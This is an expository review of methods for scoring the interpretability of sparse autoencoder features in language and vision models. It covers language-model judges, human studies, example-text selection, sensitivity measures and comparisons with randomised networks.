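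To measure neuron interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe 100 neurons and use each description to sort 20 new texts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. Its average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. They write that this score "has been shown to align closely with human assessments of neuron interpretability", citing Paulo and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues.

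The first citation refers to ratings of 81 explanations. The raters judged how well a sentence about an SAE feature fitted particular texts, not how interpretable a neuron was. Of the five scores, detection is the closest to the one in *Sparse Transformer*. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.59, with an interval of about 0.43 to 0.72. "Align closely" is a generous description of that correlation, which accounts for about a third of the variation in how people ranked the explanations.

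The second citation is SAEBench, in which Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. They call their interpretability score a standard framework and cite Paulo and colleagues for it. Any evidence SAEBench offers about agreement with people therefore comes from the first citation.

The finding about the new model may still be correct. The gap of 26 percentage points is large, and the two models' confidence intervals are far apart. The authors also inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons from the new model themselves and found a specific concept for each, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. A blind inspection of neurons from both models would test the comparison directly.

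Coherence scores for topics gained their authority in much the same way.

### Who the human judges were

The studies of features differ in who judged them and in what "agreement" means.

| Study | Human judges | Sample | Human task | Agreement with the model or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Human raters | 81 explanations | Rate how well an explanation fits a text | Rank correlation of 0.59 for detection, 0.69 for fuzzing |
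| Paulo and Belrose | The authors | 105 features | Find the intruder | Rank correlation of 0.83 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three recruits from a university | 30 features | Explain the feature and predict its activity | 97.3% match, correlation of 0.74 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Human annotators | 100 features | Grade how consistent the pattern is | Identical grades for 91% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two SAE researchers | 40 features | Grade the link between input and output | Rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 |

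One study of topics used two specialists as judges, while Hoyle and colleagues recommend at least 15 people per topic. The studies of features used numbers closer to two.

Paulo and Belrose were also less independent than the online workers who judged topics. The workers had no stake in whether a topic model did well, whereas Paulo and Belrose judged features from their own SAEs to validate their own method. Each intruder question has one correct answer, so they couldn't just give a feature a high score. But someone who has read thousands of activating texts knows what patterns to look for and will probably find more intruders than a newcomer. The 64% figure is therefore best read as what a practised person can do.

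Readers' expertise can also affect how often they agree with the model. Jin and colleagues describe their recruits as having high-school-level English, so unfamiliar words or grammar may explain some of the recruits' disagreements with GPT-5 mini. Hoyle and colleagues saw the same effect in topics full of financial abbreviations. Researchers who want to know whether a feature is understandable have to decide which readers should be able to understand it.

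More importantly, Lau and colleagues could check whether a coherence score ranked whole topic models correctly, whereas the agreement figures in the table all concern individual features or explanations. Those figures don't show whether a judge favours one type of SAE over another, as NPMI favoured one type of topic model.

Closing that gap would take many more human judgments. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents a cheaper way to collect them for explanations of neurons in vision networks, where online workers judge whether an explanation fits an image. Existing studies of this kind usually show workers only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and the answers are noisy.

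The researchers reduce the cost in two steps. First, a model helps select the most informative images, which cuts the number needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13. Then a statistical method combines the workers' answers while allowing for mistakes, so each image needs only about a third as many ratings. Together, the steps make an evaluation about 40 times cheaper. If a similar saving were possible for text, most research groups could afford a human study covering several types of SAE. But reading a text takes longer than looking at an image, and the selection step would first need testing on language-model features.

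### Errors that people and judges share

Even perfect agreement between a judge and a person would not prove that either had understood the feature, because both can make the same mistakes. If the 30 features in *C2R*'s human check were typical, GPT-5 mini was wrong about 8% of the texts, or 36 of the 450 predictions. A person disagreed with it on only about 12. Each prediction is yes or no, so the person must have made the same mistake as the model on at least 24 texts. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about three.

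When a language-model judge fails where human readers fail, it is in one respect doing what a substitute for them should do. These errors also lower the score, because researchers compare every prediction with the feature's real activity. A shared error that the test texts can't reveal is a more serious problem.

A person and a language model can agree about the feature for "don't stop" and "won't stop" while both misunderstand it. In an intruder question, four texts contain "don't stop" and the fifth almost certainly doesn't contain "stop", so both can answer correctly by looking for that word. They score 100% and agree completely, but would wrongly expect the feature to be active on "the bus stop".

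Adding human judges would not correct this mistake, because it comes from the choice of texts. The recruits in *C2R* based their explanations on the same examples as the language model, and the annotators in *ScopeSAE* graded the same strongly activating texts as GPT-4o. The mistake would show up only with texts that nearly activate the feature.

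## Do autoencoders that fit better have more interpretable features?

In a 2009 study, topic models with more topics fitted text better, but some became harder to interpret. Giving a sparse autoencoder more features or letting more of them be active at each token improves its reconstruction, but the two changes tend to move automated interpretability scores in opposite directions. Nearly all of the evidence on autoencoders comes from language-model judges, so we know much less about how either change affects people's understanding of the features.

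### Two ways to improve reconstruction

An SAE's width is its number of features, and its L0 is the average number active at a token. At a given width, a higher L0 allows the SAE to reconstruct activations more accurately. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty α and found a smooth tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, with no point at which additional active features suddenly stopped helping. They take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse features. The researcher therefore has to choose how sparse to make the SAE.

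Researchers often measure fit by putting the copy back into the language model and checking how well it still predicts text. Karvonen and colleagues define the share of the loss recovered as

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the autoencoder's copy replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when the activations are all set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 10.5, the share recovered is (2.7 − 10.5) / (2.5 − 10.5), or 97.5%.

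Good reconstruction alone doesn't make features meaningful. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for re-expressing data along new directions, reconstructs activations perfectly if it keeps every direction, but then nearly all of them are in use at every token. PCA directions scored much lower than SAE features on SAEBench's automated interpretability measure. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for every input.

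### Splitting and absorption

Changing the width or L0 can also change what a feature means. In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces a general feature with several specific ones. Jin and colleagues give the example of a "Mathematics" feature that splits into "Algebra", "Geometry" and others. Each of these may be easy to understand, but no single feature now covers mathematics.

In feature absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive on some inputs it should cover. A feature for words starting with S might be inactive on "short" because a feature for that word is active instead. Karvonen and colleagues say such a feature could be active on 95% of words that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

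The sparsity penalty encourages these gaps. Suppose reconstructing the activations at "short" takes 3 units of a direction for "starts with S" and 4 units of a perpendicular direction for the word itself. Two separate features would have activations totalling 7, while a single feature along the combined direction needs only √(3² + 4²), or 5. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty falls from 7α to 5α. TopK also encourages the combined feature, because it counts as one active feature instead of two towards the limit.

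Jin and colleagues prove that both kinds of sparsity constraint favour splitting and absorption in a simplified case with two features and equal reconstruction. Real activations fit this case less neatly, because one combined direction reconstructs "short" exactly only if "short" always needs the two original directions in the same ratio. The example still shows why width and L0 matter. A wide SAE has enough features to give every word its own, unlike a narrow one, and a higher L0 leaves more room for the general and the specific feature to be active together.

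Interpretability scores may barely reflect either problem. If one broad feature with a score of 0.80 splits into ten narrow ones that score 0.90, the SAE's average score rises even if the SAE represents nothing new. With absorption, a feature for mammals might be inactive on pigs, but an explainer that sees texts about dogs and whales will probably still write "mammals". As with the "stop" feature, random test texts would rarely show that this explanation is too broad.

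Jin and colleagues' training method reduced both splitting and absorption compared with an otherwise similar SAE, while the interpretability score stayed about the same. Someone looking only at the score would have missed these improvements.

### Width and sparsity pull the score in different directions

SAEBench is the broadest comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and a smaller model, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. To measure absorption, they trained a classifier to detect a word's first letter from the model's activations, then measured how much of the information about that letter came from features other than the letter's main ones.

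| Change to the SAE | Reconstruction | Interpretability score | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features | Better | Generally higher | Worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
| More features active at once | Better | Often lower | Better |

The scores in the third column come from GPT-4o mini, and no people rated the features. Karvonen and colleagues mostly show these results in charts, but a later audit gives figures for two published SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench test five times on each. The SAE with 16,000 features averaged 0.820 and the one with 65,000 averaged 0.839. The difference is far too large to be chance variation between runs, but it amounts to only one more correct prediction in about 53 texts. The two SAEs may differ in L0 as well as in size.

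In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found similar interpretability scores at every SAE width they tried, even when the SAE had fewer features than the activations had dimensions. The larger SAEs reconstructed better, so they explained more of the model's activity with features of about the same quality. These results came from simulation scoring on a model with 70 million parameters. The paper's main comparison used 150 features per method, which could easily miss an effect as small as the one in Chanin's runs.

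Longer training also improves reconstruction, and Chanin lists the interpretability score among the measures that improved steadily during training. So a better fit doesn't always lower the score. More features and more training tend to raise it, while a higher L0 tends to lower it.

The results are less consistent when comparing designs. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations with its first few thousand features alone, then with a larger group, and finally with all of them. This encourages the first group to represent general concepts. At low L0, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than several other designs, but they had the least absorption and did best on several tests of whether features separate labelled concepts. This resembles the 2009 result, in which the models that fitted best were not the most readable. But the oldest design, which uses ReLU and a simple penalty,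 reconstructed worst and did worse than the others on most of the remaining tests. The interpretability score can't resolve this because, according to Karvonen and colleagues, it often doesn't clearly distinguish between designs.

In one check, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each feature received another feature's direction, which ruins the reconstruction. In a reduced version of the test with 200 features, the interpretability score was 0.790 both before and after. The judge only predicts when features are active, which depends on the encoder, so changing the decoder after training can't affect the score. Any relationship between fit and the score must arise during training, when the encoder and decoder develop together.

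### Larger dictionaries and human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used human labels instead of a language-model judge in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of image models. They used two collections of photographs, one with detailed labels for birds, such as belly pattern, and one with labels for everyday objects.

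The researchers first looked for features that matched each label. Because splitting can spread a concept over several features, they allowed up to three per label and counted the group as active if any of its features was active. They measured the match with F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. A larger dictionary has more features that could match a label by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

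They then tested whether the matched features followed the concept. An image generator produced pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird's breast that was plain in the first picture and spotted in the second. The features for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off. If the first group switches on in 60% of the pairs and the second switches off in 50%, with no changes the wrong way, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 out of a possible 2. For everyday objects, the generator only removed things, so the highest possible score was 1.

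On birds, the match for TopK SAEs improved up to 2,048 features, but their score on the edited pictures peaked early and then dropped sharply. For BatchTopK, which shares a fixed number of active features among a batch of inputs, both the match and the edited-picture score worsened in the larger dictionaries. On everyday objects, the match improved with dictionary size for all four designs, then levelled off. The edited-picture score eventually declined for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but kept improving up to 2,048 features for Matryoshka SAEs. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes give the best balance.

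The edited pictures are a harder test than the match, because a feature can match a label by detecting something that often appears with it. A feature for water might match a label for a kind of bird usually photographed on lakes, but it would not respond to an edit that changed only the bird. The drop in the larger TopK dictionaries suggests that some of their improved matches arose this way. The features may also have reacted to side effects of the editing, although the researchers checked the pictures by hand.

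These results depend on people more directly than SAEBench does, but the people labelled photographs rather than interpreting features. The method ignores features whose meanings aren't on the list of labels, even if those meanings are obvious, so larger dictionaries could contain many clear features that it misses. The study therefore shows that larger dictionaries can represent a fixed set of human concepts less faithfully, but not that people find their features harder to understand.

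### When two autoencoders differ by a few hundredths

Papers that propose new SAE designs often report differences of 0.01 to 0.03 in the interpretability score. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, examined how much of a difference that size could be due to chance.

The simplest source of chance is the test itself, which draws a new sample of features on every run. For the SAE with 65,000 features, the scores of five runs had a standard deviation of 0.004. If a researcher tests two SAEs once each, the smallest difference that passes the usual 5% significance threshold is about

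2.78 × √2 × 0.004 = 0.016

The factor of √2 accounts for the uncertainty in both scores, and 2.78 accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only five runs. The smallest gap that would pass is between 0.01 and 0.02.

But this tests whether two particular SAEs score differently, whereas papers usually claim that one design is better than another. The score also fluctuates during training. Chanin trained four SAEs that differed in design and L0, and tested them at 28 points during training. The spread in scores between the SAEs was 1.8 times the typical fluctuation within one SAE's training. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2.

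If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the interpretability score's ratio of 1.8 means that the better of two SAEs would come out ahead at a single checkpoint about 84% of the time. Chanin calls choosing a winner from one checkpoint "roughly a coin flip" for measures with such low ratios, which is too pessimistic for this score. The 84% figure leaves out differences between training runs, because Chanin trained each of these SAEs only once.

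A second experiment included those differences and was closer to the comparisons researchers usually make. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points. The interpretability score did not separate the variants clearly enough to rule out chance. Only seven of the 34 measures did, and four of those were measures of reconstruction.

Other measures can't reliably rank the similar SAE variants. The rankings from different SAEBench measures had an average correlation of only 0.08 across these variants, compared with 0.44 across the four very different SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also describes benchmarks based on language models as too noisy to tell design improvements apart. It offers artificial data in which the true features are known, so researchers can check whether an SAE has found them. But this data can't help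 with interpretability scores, because artificial features have no text for a judge to read.

Even a reliable difference in the score may be too small for people to notice. Researchers could test this by mixing features from both SAEs, hiding which SAE each came from, and having people do a task such as intruder detection. They would need many features and several training runs per design, as in Chanin's second experiment.

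In Paulo and Belrose's study, people found 64% of the intruders, but their accuracy varied widely between features. If the standard deviation across features is 0.3, which fits the reported spread, detecting a true difference of 0.10 in people's accuracy between two SAEs 80% of the time would take about 140 features from each. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 3,500. Human studies so far have used between 30 and 105 features, so they could have detected only large differences even if they had compared two SAEs.

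### One benchmark as the answer key for another

Human studies of that size are expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to check a new score. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) compares its score with the results of SAEBench. Its method requires no judge and uses 5,000 pairs of stories that GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in each pair describe the same subject in contrasting ways.

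For each pair, a program averages every feature's activation over each story. The contrast score is the largest difference between the two stories for any single feature, after rescaling. A second score, for independence, is based on the feature whose activity on the pair departs most from its average over all pairs. The final score is

contrast + independence − 0.25 × sparsity

The sparsity term, despite its name, is larger when more features are active, so it lowers the scores of SAEs with a high L0. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because, of the values they tried, it gave the best agreement with SAEBench's interpretability scores, which they call "ground truth".

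Across 48 SAEs, CE-Bench without its sparsity term put 70.12% of all pairs in the same order as SAEBench, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Adding that term raised the figures to 77.30% and 0.71. Random guessing would match SAEBench on about half of the pairs. The researchers chose the term's weight using the same 48 SAEs, so agreement on new ones could be lower.

CE-Bench agrees fairly well with SAEBench, which makes it useful for predicting SAEBench scores with little compute. It provides only indirect evidence about human understanding, because SAEBench's score is a form of detection, and detection scores had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings of 81 explanations.

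Correlation isn't transitive. If A and B have a correlation of 0.71 and B and C have a correlation of 0.59, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.99. The inference is even weaker here because the first correlation compares whole SAEs and the second compares individual explanations. CE-Bench's agreement with SAEBench therefore can't establish that CE-Bench tracks human judgment well, though it might.

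Tuning one score to match another can also copy the other's biases. CE-Bench found that SAEs with fewer active features were more interpretable, but its formula subtracts points for active features. Like SAEBench, it also found that wider SAEs were more interpretable. The two results may not be independent evidence, because a wider SAE has more chances to contain one feature that reacts strongly to a pair of stories, and each part of the CE-Bench score depends on a single feature.

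### The comparison nobody has made

The weaker conclusion from 2009, that fit is a poor guide to readability, seems to apply to SAEs too. A researcher who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone would favour a high L0, which often lowers the interpretability score, and would pass over Matryoshka SAEs even though they do better on labelled concepts.

The stronger conclusion that better fit makes features harder to understand has not been shown for SAEs. Automated judges' scores tend to rise with width and training, which is evidence against it as a general rule. But those scores can also rise through feature splitting, and they can miss feature absorption. The human labels in Klotz and colleagues' study suggest that better fit does make features harder to understand for some designs and sizes.

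Chang and colleagues answered part of this question for topic models by giving people the same tasks for every model. None of the SAE studies discussed here did that for different widths or L0 values. A study that did would have to change one setting at a time, because Chang and colleagues' results mix the effects of better fit and more topics. It would also need a task that involves several features at once, such as finding everything an SAE represents about mathematics, because splitting could make each feature easier to recognise but that task harder.

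## How the choice of example texts changes the score

A comparison of two SAEs is fair only if researchers scored both on texts chosen the same way. A feature can be active in thousands of places, but the explainer usually reads 5 to 40 texts, and the judge often doesn't read many more. Many researchers pick the texts with the strongest activations because patterns are easiest to spot there, but this can make a feature look much clearer than it is.

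### One neuron with three patterns

Researchers noticed the danger before automated scoring existed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model whose last layer turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron's activation and read the ten sentences that activated each neuron most.

The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A reader who saw only one of these lists could have written a confident explanation that did not fit the other two.

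Neuron 221 was not unusual. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But the patterns changed with the texts, and the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of texts.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme ones in any direction tend to share a subject, even if the direction does not represent that subject. Annotators found patterns in 82% of the sentence lists for randomly chosen directions. Each collection of texts also occupies its own region, so the most extreme sentences in a direction differ between collections. Differences between annotators contributed too, since some reported nearly three times as many patterns per list as others.

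These neurons summarised whole sentences, so the numbers may not hold for SAE features, but the advice to test an explanation on several collections of text still applies. Bills and colleagues likewise warned that even their high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those they had used.

### Strong activations and all the others

The inputs that activate a neuron most can account for a tiny part of what it does, so an explanation based on them could leave out almost everything else. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that in image models, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 0.258% of its total impact on average, and the top 100 for 1.522%. Each of the 15 had about nine times the impact of an average image, but together they made up only 0.03% of the collection.

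The same problem arises with SAE features, although they are active less often. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 is active on about 1,000 tokens in a sample of 10 million. If each of the top 20 texts contains one active token, together they include 2% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

A neuron or feature's weaker activations may follow a different pattern from its strongest ones. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that the explanation of an image neuron changes with the range of activations it has to cover. In a language model, Cunningham and colleagues found that one dimension of the activations responded largely to apostrophes at its strongest, but apostrophes explained very little of its activity at middle and low levels. An SAE feature for apostrophes was more consistent, since its weaker activations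 were on similar tokens, such as other punctuation.

EleutherAI found that even for SAE features, weak activations were less related to a feature's apparent meaning and harder to score. People also find intruders less often when activations are weaker.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the test texts to see how much strong activations raise a score. In their usual test, the judge predicted activations on five fragments with very high activations and five random ones, 640 tokens in total. When they used only random fragments, the scores were significantly lower, as Bills and colleagues had found for neurons. SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

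Random fragments can also make a score too low. Such a small sample will rarely include a strong activation, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to underestimate the true correlation. Their random fragments also weren't representative of all text, because the feature's activation had to vary within each fragment, which excluded fragments where it never activated.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured how mixing top and random texts hides overly broad explanations. They took correct explanations and extended them to about twice as many inputs, choosing the extra ones at random, which should lower the correlation. It fell for 99.9% of neurons on a uniform sample, but for only 60% on a sample of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. They also used neurons with known meanings to test how well each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation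 reached 0.88 with uniform samples and 0.66 with mixed ones.

Some researchers deliberately emphasise strong activations. An August 2024 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a measure that weights each result by the text's activation as a share of the feature's maximum activation. Suppose a judge is right about two texts with shares of 1.0 and 0.8 and wrong about two with shares of 0.1 each. Its accuracy is 50% unweighted but 1.8/2.0, or 90%, weighted. The weighted figure suits someone who will act only on strong activations, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what any activation of the feature means.

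### Too specific or too broad

The choice of texts also affects what the explainer writes. For more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from the strongest activations with explanations written from the whole range. They scored both kinds on texts from every level of activation. Explanations from the strongest activations were better at rejecting inactive texts, but they missed more of the weakly active ones and scored lower on average.

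Two features show what can go wrong in each direction. The table shortens the explanations.

| Feature | Examples the explainer saw | Explanation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strongest activations | A buffer that separates, shields or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| A | All levels | Buffers, zones or cushions, or words such as "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| B | Strongest activations | Descriptions of food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
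| B | All levels | Words near prepositions, articles and terms for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The wider sample suggests that feature A responds to the letters "buff" as well as the idea of protection, which its strongest activations alone would not suggest. For feature B, the weaker examples obscured a clear theme, and the explainer gave a grammatical description so general that it was almost useless.

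Explanations based on the whole range of activations have an advantage because the explainer's examples resemble the test texts, which EleutherAI notes should raise scores. If the judge had seen only the strongest activations, as in many evaluations, the test would not have revealed the weakness of the narrow explanations.

### Texts a feature misses

Even a test that covers every level of activation can miss a serious fault. Suppose a collection of a million texts contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a feature is active on 300 of them and on nothing else. All of its active texts fit the explanation "harmful requests". As with the "stop" feature, a random sample of inactive texts will rarely expose the problem, because a sample of 100 has only about a 7% chance of including any of the 700 harmful requests the feature missed. The explanation will usually score 100%, but anyone who used the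 feature to detect harmful requests would miss 70% of them.

Adding examples with weaker activations can't reveal the texts a feature misses, because the feature doesn't activate on them at all. To find them, researchers have to collect texts that match the feature's supposed meaning and then check which ones don't activate it.

*Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (Turner, Jermyn and Batson, 2024), a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active when its concept is present. If an explanation names the concept, this probability equals the explanation's precision.

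In one study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched 160,000 short texts for concepts that Anthropic had earlier linked to features of Claude 3 Sonnet. The features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most of the relevant texts. One passage explained why nerve fibres don't grow through scar tissue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its relevance to neuroscience 10 out of 10, but the brain science feature was not active on any token.

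The SAE may still represent the concept through several features. Turner and colleagues found another feature that was often active near the word "brain" where the original was not. A different feature for the history of tourist attractions was active on every text that Claude rated at least 9 for that concept. The original descriptions may also have been too broad, with "brain science" covering more than the feature did.

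*FADE* measures responsiveness and purity separately. Responsiveness is high if texts that match a feature's description activate the feature, and purity is high if little else does. For one feature of a Llama model, *FADE* reports a description with good responsiveness but almost no purity. A second description had lower responsiveness but much higher purity, so which description is better depends on the measure.

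### Sensitivity without a description

If a text written from a feature's description fails to activate the feature, the description may be poor or the feature may be insensitive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, rule out the first cause by generating texts from examples instead of a description. For each feature, they collect 15 short texts that activate it, including the ten with the highest activations. GPT-4.1 mini then writes ten new texts that keep what the examples share and vary in the same ways. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. Adding an automatically generated description to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

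In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They dropped features that were rarely active or that often stopped activating when the program shortened their texts, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity, but the correlation between sensitivity and SAEBench's interpretability score was only 0.24.

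Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight features scored above 0.9 and had a sensitivity of zero.

Tian and colleagues warn that three of those eight may be artefacts. The new texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, but the feature may have needed earlier context. Across all features, about 30% of new texts had five or fewer tokens before those words. These texts were less likely to activate their feature, although most still did. Ten texts is also a small sample for judging a single feature, since a feature that activates on a quarter of suitable texts would activate on none of the ten about 6% of the time.

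The new texts may also have failed because they were poor imitations. To test this, annotators judged 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with 24 real activating texts and 16 texts written for other features, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, and called only one failed text unrelated. However, at least one author was among the annotators, and with only 24 real texts, the true gap could be as large as 20 percentage points. Poor imitations could therefore explain some failures, but probably not most.

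A feature may also depend on a condition that neither GPT-4.1 mini nor the annotators noticed in the 15 examples. The feature responds consistently to that condition, but a person who reads the examples will still make wrong predictions about when it activates.

High sensitivity is weaker evidence than low sensitivity because the new texts imitated a small set of mostly strong examples. The new texts rarely copied long passages, but they didn't have to cover everything a reader would include in the concept. This may be why most features scored well on them, while the features that Turner and colleagues tested on a broad range of existing texts scored badly.

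Tian and colleagues also looked at eight randomly chosen features with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 but an interpretability score of 0.6 or less. Most seemed interpretable to them, and they blame the low scores on noise in the automatic scoring. A score that low means at least six mistakes on SAEBench's 14 texts, including at least two on random texts. Mistakes on random texts would fit an explanation that was too vague.

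The impression of these features came from activating texts, where features tend to look clearest. But a language model given 15 examples could also write new texts that activated these features, which is hard to do without a recognisable pattern.

Wide SAEs tend to get higher interpretability scores but have lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It rose when more features were active at once. Feature absorption, one known cause of low sensitivity, increases with SAE width and decreases when more features are active.

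The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features were active. They also report it for seven smaller SAE designs, although the averages after filtering were close to 0.98 at every width. Filtering removed 51% of the tested features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest SAEs, so the sensitivity of most features in very wide SAEs is unknown.

### What a report has to state

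These tests all measure something about interpretability, but their texts differ so much that their scores aren't comparable.

| Test | Texts chosen because the feature is active | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Five with very high activations | Five random fragments in which the activation varies |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100, with ten from each tenth of the range | 100 inactive texts |
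| SAEBench | Two with the highest activations, two sampled with a preference for high ones | Ten random texts |
| Tian and colleagues | None | Ten new texts, modelled on 15 activating ones |

A report should name the collection of texts and its size, since a different collection can change the pattern. It should give the activation levels of the explainer's and judge's examples, and any weighting. It should also give the text length, because some features need more context, and list the features the researchers excluded, especially when comparing SAEs of different widths.

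The description "sampled from the whole range" is too vague because it omits how many examples come from each part of the range. *Semantic Regexes* gives an exact rule. It takes 20% of the active examples from the top activations and the rest from four bands: the weakest half, the next quarter, the next fifth and the strongest 5%. If the bands contribute equally, the weakest half supplies only 20% of the active examples, while the strongest 5% supplies between 20% and 40%, depending on how many of the top activations also fall in that band.

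The report should also state how many inactive texts there were and where they came from, because researchers almost always include far fewer than occur naturally. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, corrects for uneven sampling by weighting the inputs, so an input that is 100 times as likely to be sampled counts for one hundredth as much.

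Correcting for the share of active texts in the sample can greatly lower an explanation's measured precision. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 texts, and a judge sees 50 active and 50 inactive ones. The judge accepts 45 of the active texts and 5 of the inactive ones as matching the explanation, so its precision in the sample is 45/50, or 90%. But each active text in the sample represents 2 texts in the collection, and each inactive one represents 198. Across the whole collection, the judge would accept about 90 active texts and 990 inactive ones, so the precision would be about 8%. That estimate depends heavily on the five inactive texts the judge accepted, so a reliable figure would require many more than 50 inactive texts.

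## High scores from random networks and partly random autoencoders

Better test texts make a score fairer, but they don't show what a high score is evidence of. Researchers can investigate this with a null comparison, in which they remove whatever the score is supposed to detect and check whether the score falls. For example, when Paulo and colleagues assigned explanations at random, fuzzing scores fell close to chance level. The score therefore depends on having the right explanation, but it could still be just as high for an untrained network. Two groups of researchers have tested this by replacing learned numbers with random ones.

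### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token as its first step.

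| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Before training | Random starting values | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Randomised except embeddings | Random | Learned |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers each time a token occurs |

For the two randomised versions, the researchers drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, to keep the overall scale the same. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether marked tokens fit an explanation.

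In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The noise control has all of the trained model's weights and lacks only a stable link between a word and its embedding. The score therefore depends heavily on that link, and much less on whether the network has learned anything.

A sample of 100 features can't rule out small differences. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, a gap of up to about 0.04 between two SAEs could be due to chance. But a score that mainly detected learning should have produced a much larger gap.

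Small models are a partial exception. Heap and colleagues report that random versions of models such as Pythia-70M had relatively low scores, and that the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had also found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The evidence for Pythia-70M is mixed, because the appendix to Heap and colleagues' paper describes the detailed results for that model as similar across versions.

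The size of the SAEs might partly explain why the gap narrows, but it can't be the whole explanation. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAE could give every token its own feature. But when Pythia-1B was given an SAE with only about 4,000 features, the interpretability scores stayed similar, even though the SAE reconstructed activations clearly worse.

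### Features for single words

The paper shows a few randomly sampled features from each version of the largest model. In the fully randomised network, one feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In the network before training, another was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes.

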